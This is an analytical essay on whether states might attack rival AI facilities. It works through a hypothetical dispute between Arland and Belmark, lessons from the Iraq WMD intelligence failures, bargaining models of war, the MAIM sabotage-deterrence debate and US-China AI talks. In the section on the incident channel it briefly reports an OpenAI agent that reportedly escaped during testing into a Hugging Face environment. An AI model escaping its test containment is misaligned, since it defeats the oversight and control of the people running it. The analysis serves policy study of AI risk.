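In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted production of chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded five months later. In 2005 the presidential WMD Commission told President Bush in a letter, quoted by the Arms Control Association, that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments". The commission's *Case Study* traces the errors step by step, and Arland could easily repeat several of them.

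Much of the biological weapons case against Iraq rested on one defector. An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball said that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories, and between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 reports from him. A foreign intelligence service controlled access to him, and the Pentagon's service did not try to check his reliability itself. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images of one site showed a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts guessed that the wall might be temporary and meant to fool them. The CIA formally declared his reports fabricated in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

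Arland is in a better position with its engineer because it can question her directly. But analysts believed Curveball because his account was technical and detailed, and hers is too. Her account also confirms what some of Arland's ministers already feared.

The agencies also made their theory almost impossible to refute. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the dimensions and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. In the calculation above, a look like this would detect 100 percent of real dangers but also give a false alarm 100 percent of the time when there was no danger, so it should not change p. Arland's analysts make the same mistake if they treat evidence of a dangerous system as proof and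 a lack of evidence as proof of concealment.

The case that Iraq had chemical weapons depended on tanker trucks of a type it had used to move them in the 1980s. Analysts who saw the trucks at suspect sites inferred that chemical weapons were present. They inferred from the number of trucks that the army already had the weapons, and inferred from this that Iraq had restarted production. Even if each inference had an 80 percent chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be only 51 percent. The WMD Commission found that the agencies had not accounted for the uncertainty of earlier inferences when they made later ones. After the war, analysts who reexamined the most suspicious site concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply work.

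Even the apparent rise in truck traffic may have been partly an illusion. In March 2002 the United States began taking many more pictures of suspected weapons sites, and some analysts did not know it. The analysts saw more trucks partly because they had more photographs. Arland has presumably pointed more satellites at Belmark since the engineer defected, so it should expect to see more vehicles and activity there even if nothing has changed.

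Three other sources also seemed to corroborate Curveball's story. One later took back his account. The Pentagon had already warned that another was a fabricator but never withdrew his report, which reappeared in the October assessment. The third supplied a single report.

Two independent alarms would raise Arland's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.3 to 97 percent. If the second source is only repeating the first, the estimate is still 79 percent, and if the first source is lying, Arland has learned nothing. The commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily briefings, where repeated articles from one source looked like confirmation.

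The analysts' starting point was reasonable. Saddam had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors, and after the 1991 war the agencies had found a nuclear program far more advanced than they had estimated. They were determined not to miss another threat. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy his stocks, so even a good spy might not have settled the question. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It mainly criticized them for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was.

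Waiting a few months would have carried little risk of losing the chance to act. Most agencies thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 at the earliest, and UN inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002. The calculation above would therefore have favoured gathering more evidence. If the engineer is right about the deadline, waiting is riskier for Arland, which has less time to discover the same weaknesses in its evidence.

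### Precaution and the one percent doctrine

Some officials thought that the quality of the evidence should matter much less. In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his book in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that the government had to respond to even a 1 percent chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda build a bomb as if it were certain.

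Cheney's rule is based on a sound idea, that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves serious attention. City Journal quotes Sunstein's remark that a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50 percent chance of 200, and the expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases. But the rule treats the 1 percent chance as a certainty, which is a bad mistake. With Arland's original numbers, a strike on a certain danger is worth 45, while a strike on a 1 percent danger is worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The rule would also commit Arland to bombing every site with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and there might be dozens.

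In environmental policy, the precautionary principle holds that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm, and its strong versions require whoever creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) argue that the American security strategy of September 2002 applied the same principle to war by requiring suspect states to show that they had no forbidden weapons. They also observe that the political left tends to favour precaution on the environment and oppose it in war, while the right does the reverse.

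If the burden of proof shifts to the suspected state, an innocent state may be unable to meet it. Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and could not later prove that it had. Belmark would find it just as hard to prove that none of its chips had ever trained a dangerous model. Arland could reasonably ask Belmark to admit inspectors, but treating Belmark's failure to prove its innocence as grounds for war would make a false alarm almost certain if the site is harmless.

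The deeper problem is that precaution also applies to the strike. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) rejects the strong version of the principle as "literally paralyzing", because every option, including inaction, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. A minister who invokes it to justify bombing Belmark has usually ignored the risk of war. Stern and Wiener want governments to compare all the risks that an action reduces and creates, and they propose that a White House office review security measures this way, as one already does for environmental rules. Such a review would be awkward to run in secret and within weeks, but Arland could at least ask a separate team to estimate the risk of war before the cabinet hears the case for a strike.

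Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) still supports special measures against worst cases, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Short of a strike, Arland can harden its networks, move its forces to safer places and open a line of communication with Belmark. It can do these things at a much lower probability of danger than a strike would require, because it loses little if the alarm is false.

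### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of this takes p as given, but nobody can calculate p, because there is no record of similar AI systems to calculate it from. Economists call this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes. Arland's 0.3 is a judgment, and another team of analysts might reasonably have said 0.05 or 0.6.

One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. In the invented case, this rule favours doing nothing, although ministers who talk about worst cases usually expect it to favour a strike. The worst result of doing nothing is the catastrophe, which counts as 100. The worst result of a strike is that Arland suffers both the catastrophe and a war, which together count as 141. Maximin would favour a strike only if the strike were certain to work, because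 its worst result would then be a war, which counts as 41.

Ranges are more helpful. Suppose the ministers can agree only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.5. The threshold for preferring a strike to doing nothing is 0.10, which is inside the range, so they still can't decide. If they come to believe that talks would work as well as a strike, they can reject the strike without agreeing on p. If they believe a strike has only a one in ten chance of averting the catastrophe, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5, and no value in the range clearly justifies a strike. Arguing about p may therefore be less useful to the cabinet than arguing about how well a strike or talks would work.

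The other inputs are guesses too, and Arland is probably biased about some of them. John Q (2004), in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, argues for a general rule against preventive war because people know little and tend to overestimate their own capabilities. He considers the objection that ignorance also affects predictions about what will happen without a war, but argues that the symmetry is only apparent. One reason to agree is that overconfidence makes a strike seem more likely to work and less likely to start a war, and both errors favour striking. Fear of Belmark could also inflate Arland's estimate of p. A bias towards patience is less obvious, although a cabinet that dreads a hard decision may have one.

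Some people would also object to measuring a war and the end of humanity on one scale. Sunstein notes that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it differs in kind from other losses and that no sum of money is equivalent to it. Human extinction would be a stronger case. Writing 100 for the catastrophe and 40 for the war implies that two and a half wars are as bad as losing everyone, which few people believe. The 1,000 in the earlier table, or a far larger number, would be closer to how bad they think extinction is. A larger number would make a strike easier to justify, but only if the strike has a real chance of preventing extinction and the war could not cause it.

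### When several states could strike

Other governments besides Arland may have heard the engineer's story. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases in which any one of several actors can do something that affects them all. Even if everyone means well and judges without bias, the actor who most overestimates the benefits will be the one who goes ahead. If each of N actors has a chance e of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − e)^N.

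Suppose that Belmark's site is harmless and that six states could destroy it. Each assesses the site independently, with the same 10 percent false-alarm rate as before, and strikes if it judges the site dangerous. The chance that at least one of them bombs it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent, compared with 10 percent if only one state could strike. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, four actors are enough to bring the chance of a mistake to about 50 percent.

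They describe several remedies. The actors can pool their evidence, or each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, increasing that threshold with the number of actors. The six states could also agree that none of them will strike until a certain number have raised the alarm.

| Alarms needed before anyone strikes | Chance of striking a harmless site | Chance of sparing a dangerous one |
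|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | Almost zero |
| Two | 11% | Less than 0.01% |
| Three | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| All six | Almost zero | 47% |

The last row shows the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues also treat as part of the curse. If every state has a veto, the state that most underestimates the danger decides for all of them, as can happen in the UN Security Council. Requiring two or three alarms does far better than either extreme.

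The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for all. Arland will care less about Belmark's dead than about its own, which makes a mistaken strike more likely than the formula suggests. The arithmetic favours the remedy of going along with the group, but *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour it. One of their examples does give it some support. The physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction until war broke out in 1939, when fear of a German bomb led him to tell a colleague, which helped to start the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

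The table also assumes that the six looks are independent. Before the invasion of Iraq, other major intelligence services also believed that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, so a rule requiring three alarms would not have prevented the error. If the engineer has told her story to all six governments, their agreement adds very little to what Arland already knew from her.

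## How a strike or the fear of one leads to war

Arland's ministers guessed that a strike had a 10 percent chance of starting a war. Understanding why governments fight could help them improve that guess. Political scientists often explain war as a failure to reach a settlement that would have left both sides better off. Several writers on AI and preventive attack start from this theory, which also explains how a war could break out before anyone has bombed a data center.

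### Why governments fight when they could settle

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war. War kills people and destroys wealth, so whatever the result of a war, both governments would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting.

Suppose Arland and Belmark are competing for influence over their smaller neighbours, and that influence is worth 100 in total. Arland would win 60 percent of it by force, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to Arland and 40 − 10 = 30 to Belmark. Any settlement that gives Arland between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. That range is 20 wide, the same as the combined damage from the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room to settle.

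One of Fearon's explanations for war is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If Belmark believes that Arland would win only 30 percent by force, it will concede at most 40, while Arland will hold out for 50. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each gains by looking stronger than it is, so neither believes the other. AI makes such disagreements more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a government might go to war confident of winning after a hidden cyberattack had crippled it.

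Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem. No court or police force can make a government keep its word, so a government may reject terms it would otherwise accept because it expects the other side to break them later.

### When power is about to shift

In 2006 Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued that several kinds of commitment problem share one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Patell and Guest cite his work as the standard example of how bargaining can fail and lead to war even when each side knows everything about the other. Suppose Belmark's new system will cut the share Arland could win by force from 60 percent to 20 percent.

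| | Today | After Belmark finishes its system |
|---|---|---|
| Share Arland would win by force | 60 | 20 |
| What fighting is worth to Arland, after costs | 50 | 10 |
| Most that Belmark would concede to avoid fighting | 70 | 30 |

Arland can get 50 by fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most 30, because Belmark would rather fight than give up more. Belmark may promise 55 today, but it will have no reason to give that much once it is stronger, and both governments know this. The shift of 40 exceeds the war's joint cost of 20, so no later offer can match fighting now. If Arland's share fell only to 45, Belmark could later offer up to 55, and the two could stay at peace.

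The example ignores anything that Belmark could hand over today. Suppose it gave Arland a quarter of the disputed influence, or 25, at once, and Arland could keep it. Arland could then expect at most 25 more from the remaining 75, which is 20 percent of that amount (15) plus the 10 that Belmark would give up to avoid a war. The total of 50 equals the value of fighting, so any larger concession could prevent war. Money and territory can work this way, but a promise about how Belmark will use its AI cannot, because it takes effect only after the shift.

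The example also treats the shift as certain and assumes that war would prevent it. If either is in doubt, the 40 should be multiplied by the chance that the shift is real and by the chance that war would prevent it. Peace remains possible as long as the result is below 20. If Arland thinks the shift is 80 percent likely and that war has an even chance of preventing it, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 16, and some settlement would suit Arland better than war.

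Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt about an American lead in AI: whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If each has a 70 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 34 percent. At those odds, Arland would expect to lose only about 14 points, too little to justify a war even if victory were sure to prevent the shift. The rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary.

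This is reassuring, but it shows only that a good enough settlement exists. Belmark might later offer Arland only 10, the least Arland would accept, instead of 30, the most Belmark would be willing to give. If Arland expects this, it may fight over a much smaller shift.

The model fits the fear of domination better than the fear of losing control of AI. If Belmark's system is going to escape, finishing it gives Belmark no extra bargaining power. The two governments then disagree about whether the system will escape, which is an information problem that better evidence could solve.

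### Why a limited strike may not stay limited

Arland and Belmark could do each other great harm, so 10 is a low figure for the harm each would suffer in a war. If the figure were 60, fighting today would be worth nothing to Arland, and it would accept almost any peace. A minister who still wants to strike must therefore believe that Belmark will not retaliate, just as Syria did not in 2007.

Belmark might retaliate after a strike simply to make another one less attractive. If it built another data center, Arland would have the same reason to attack as before. Arland's attempt to escape one commitment problem would thus create another, because Belmark would have little reason to believe a promise that this strike was the last. Belmark would have more reason for doubt because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months after their first campaign.

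Belmark may also take the attack as a larger escalation than the attacker intended, a risk Delaney attributes to the close ties between AI infrastructure and economic and military power. A strike on the site could shut down hospital records or part of the army's logistics, and Belmark's generals would have to decide within hours whether it was the start of a wider war.

### Projects that rivals cannot see

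Some shifts in power happen by themselves, as when one economy grows faster than another. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro observed in 2014 that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to arm. If its rivals can see that decision, their threat of preventive war should deter it, and neither the shift nor a war occurs. The risk of war arises when a government thinks it can finish arming in secret.

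In the example, Belmark holds 40 units of the disputed influence today. It would hold 80 if it finished its system unnoticed, but only 30 if Arland noticed and went to war. Belmark does better on average by building if the chance of Arland noticing is below 80 percent. At exactly 80 percent, building is worth 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40, the same as not building.

Arland can make the same calculation, and may attack because it suspects a project that it has not found. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely governments are to launch them against states that are not arming. Part of the reason is that an effective threat deters many real projects, so innocent states make up more of the remaining suspects. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

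AI projects are partly visible and partly secret, so Belmark could hope to pass off a dangerous project as a commercial one, and Arland could mistake a commercial project for a dangerous one.

### The fear of being hit first

In 1960, Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear strategy, described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot out of the same fear.

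Suppose Arland would lose 30 by striking first, 80 if Belmark struck first, and nothing if peace held. Arland should strike if it thinks Belmark is more than 37.5 percent likely to attack, since 30 ÷ 80 = 0.375. Both governments could start out far less worried than that. But if Arland moves aircraft closer in case talks fail, Belmark may think an attack is more likely and put its missiles on alert, which makes Arland more worried. Belmark might then attack Arland's air bases to save its own data center, starting a war without anyone having struck an AI facility.

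Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could increase the fear of a disarming first strike by automating warfare, which leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Even if unjustified, that fear could make a government quick to attack.

This kind of fear can also fade. If Arland's missiles could survive any first strike, its loss from suffering one might be 35 instead of 80, and it would strike only if it thought an attack at least 86 percent likely. Anything that makes a first strike less rewarding gives each government more time to learn that the other does not want a war.

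### How likely a preventive attack over AI is

In a May 2025 working paper, Burdette and Demelash of RAND asked whether states would go to war to win AGI's advantages or deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), in issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, quotes the four variables in RAND's final report: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

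The first three correspond to parts of the bargaining example. The fourth matters because a leader who expects war in any case will not see its harm as a reason to wait. If Arland were certain that Belmark would attack in two years, it would compare a 60 percent chance of winning now with a 20 percent chance later, and fighting now would look better however terrible both wars were.

According to the passages Clark quotes, preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the changes will come quickly and the first country's lead will last. They would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without setting off a general war that left them just as badly off. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders will probably feel they have time to catch up.

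Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Unexpectedly, they thought a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but compares the likelihood of "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. The change makes sense because an attack may not grow into a war. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, for example, did not.

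A state that already has AGI may expect to lose less and achieve more by using force than a state that is falling behind does, which could explain the comparison. One reason for caution about the finding is that the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although a few prominent people urged it to. But if the finding is right, Arland could still face war after Belmark finished its system, because Belmark might bomb Arland's own data centers to keep its lead.

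RAND's "low" is a judgment without a number, and it depends heavily on what leaders believe. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials who come to understand how powerful AI might be also become more likely to favour an attack. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also neglect the danger of losing control. Keeping leaders ignorant is a poor way to prevent war, though, because they might learn of the danger suddenly, during a crisis.

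Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the rival would otherwise gain a decisive advantage, especially if its AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Leaders have accepted such risks before. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

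An attack on AI facilities is also easier to imagine once a war has begun for some other reason, as in the Gulf and in Ukraine in 2026. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over the island had started.

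Countries that cannot compete in AI may be more likely than China to attack an American project. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason to attack because it has little hope of catching up. China might expect to follow closely behind the United States, or to steal its models, and so have less to fear from waiting.

### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the danger of preventive war is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. A government races because it believes the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true and rival governments understand it, they have a strong reason to attack before the race ends. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, and would undermine liberal democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the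 new AI cold war*. They call this the Manhattan trap, after the project that built the first atomic bomb.

People who favour racing often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates their view with a game in which a country scores 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

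Suppose the danger of a preventive attack lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Holding back is then the best reply to a country that holds back, though racing is still the best reply to one that races. Each country should hold back if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will too. Their interests are no longer opposed, but they still need to trust each other to hold back.

The outcome is gloomier in RAND's game-theoretic model, by Philip Root. The two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the outcome worse. The prospects for cooperation improve when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

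This path to war depends on rivals sharing the racer's belief that superintelligence would bring dominance. An American official might think that Beijing will not realise this until it is too late. If that were right, a race might well avoid a war, though it would still risk losing control of the AI. But the stakes would be hard to keep quiet, because several American companies say openly that they are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work.

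### Whether threats of sabotage could keep the peace

MAIM, or deterrence by threat of sabotage, aims to use the fear of attack to stop an AI race before it starts. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, it assumes that AI projects are visible enough, and sabotage effective enough, for the threat to work. Three critiques appeared in March and April 2025. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published the first, a RAND commentary titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and David Abecassis tested MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence in an essay for MIRI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) published the main reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that September.

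Wildeford and Delaney see no event in AI projects as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, since the projects can grow in small steps. Abecassis adds that a model can become good at AI research without being designed for it, because a model that writes better software will also help to write better AI. Developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies will find it harder still. Abecassis also argues that the case for threatening sabotage is circular. The threat is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government cannot credibly threaten a project it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it.

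Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the start of an intelligence recursion, in which AI takes over AI research, is a clear enough red line. Abecassis fears that this process could move too fast for any response, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold.

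The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it seems. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, and the only doubt would be how Washington would respond, but rivals may not know that anything has happened in an AI project. The proposed line may also be blurred, since Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents' crucial role in building AI is arguably an early stage of the same process. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, around the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor that more easily, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

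Even a clear line won't deter a rival if the threat behind it is weak. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens it with other losses even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial, and Abecassis doubts that it would do much to stop one. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

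Rehman and colleagues add that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 and that an attempt costs 10. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, trying is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, while giving up is worth 0. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter the attempt by itself. To be sure of deterring a determined country, rivals would have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous.

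Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the country races anyway. The country would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, leaving less for research, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it refused all talks and inspections, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. This defence is sensible, but it gives up the original theory's prediction that a rational government would not start the race.

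The country making the threat also has to be willing to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If the United States expected that, it could ignore their threat and strengthen its position by promising massive retaliation and hiding the state of its own projects. Wildeford and Delaney admit that this would also be risky.

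Bombing a civilian data center would break with accepted practice, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. They also argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who was responsible, because sabotage damages the project either way.

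That last argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that thinks its training run failed by accident receives no warning, and one that knows who is responsible can retaliate, so the attacker has to choose between sending a message and staying hidden.

The most serious complaint is that MAIM might cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr repeats a warning from the RAND critique that each side would study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could lead to a hair-trigger balance of terror. He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that striking first would not save them from retaliation, because MAIM is built around striking first.

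Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence, and a country such as Russia might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Clearer warnings, gradual escalation and inspections should make a mistaken attack less likely. They are right about where the danger comes from, but inspections and agreed limits would do most to reduce it, and governments could in principle adopt these without making sabotage a doctrine. The dispute is therefore partly about whether anyone would agree to inspections without the threat of sabotage.

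Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that events go as MAIM predicts. The same estimates imply about a 17 percent chance that the attacks cause that delay and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the path most likely to end in a major war. These numbers are one analyst's judgment, but anyone who finds MAIM reassuring should have some reason to think the chance of that path is much lower than 17 percent.

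Mazarr doubts that governments will face such a stark choice. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country impose its will. Powell's argument concerns rapid shifts in power. In a slow one, a declining country would keep most of its influence for years while it adjusted. If Mazarr is right, the case for both preventive war and MAIM is much weaker. Mazarr accepts that leaders could still act on a mistaken belief that the decisive moment had come.

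Mazarr also rejects the idea that states should leave their data centers unfortified, and wants them hardened, dispersed, defended and concealed. RAND's final report on preventive attack likewise recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites. The bargaining example gives some support both to fortifying sites and to leaving them unfortified. If Belmark can rebuild easily, a strike is less likely to stop the shift in power, so Arland has less reason to attack. But while Belmark is still building the stronger site, Arland may feel that it is about to lose its last chance to strike.

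Hiding a facility is harder to justify than reinforcing one in plain sight. Visible reinforcement reduces what Arland would gain from an attack without making Arland more suspicious. If its rival might be hiding a facility, Arland has to guess whether one exists, and Debs and Monteiro warn that a government in that position may attack a rival that is building nothing.

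## Diplomacy with the state that controls the facility

Belmark could remove much of Arland's suspicion by showing it what the site is for, which Arland cannot learn by bombing the building. Arland also has information to offer. Its engineer says several of her former colleagues doubt they can control the new system. Belmark's leaders may never have heard this, especially if a private company runs the site, and a quiet message from Arland might be enough to make them ask about it.

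Arland's decision depends as much on how much talks can achieve as on whether the engineer is right. In the earlier calculation, talks were the better choice even if the danger was certain, as long as they were as likely to work as a strike.

Patell and Guest see several uses for diplomacy between a country with a large lead in AI and its rivals. Officials who meet regularly learn something about each other's aims, even though diplomats have reasons to mislead. They can find shared interests, such as curing diseases, and build the contacts they would need to negotiate a binding agreement. They can also find out whether the other side believes their promises and whether it is considering an attack. But a private assurance is cheap talk, because Belmark would give the same one whether or not it was planning to dominate Arland.

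### The American and Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Unofficial talks went further. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a meeting in Dubai where experts from both countries used specific scenarios to work out what each side meant by "loss of control". This is useful groundwork because even Western definitions differ on whether the loss must be permanent.

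In September 2026 the US and China added AI to their trade negotiations. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead the AI talks and had held a first session by the end of that month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. President Xi Jinping then visited the White House. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), he said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse.

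According to the White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives nearly identical terms but calls the subject artificial intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the name does not mean that the governments agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability.

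Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In an essay for Tsinghua CISS, Xiao Qian mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has said whether the United States would have to report such an escape to China if it affected only American companies. Governments will miss early signs if they report only disasters, but officials will soon stop reading the messages if every odd result is reported.

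On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had also suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. The two governments then confirmed the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is not clear whether that round went ahead or what it produced.

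The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen a week earlier had a more definite result. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This should make an automated system less likely to answer a false alarm with an attack. However, a government could satisfy the rule by having an officer approve whatever the system recommends, and a rival would find it hard to tell whether the officer was exercising any judgment.

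None of this reduces the motive to race. Before the September talks, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development itself. But Bessent said competition for supremacy would continue and called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any international regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Two days before the summit began, his administration tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

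Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results.

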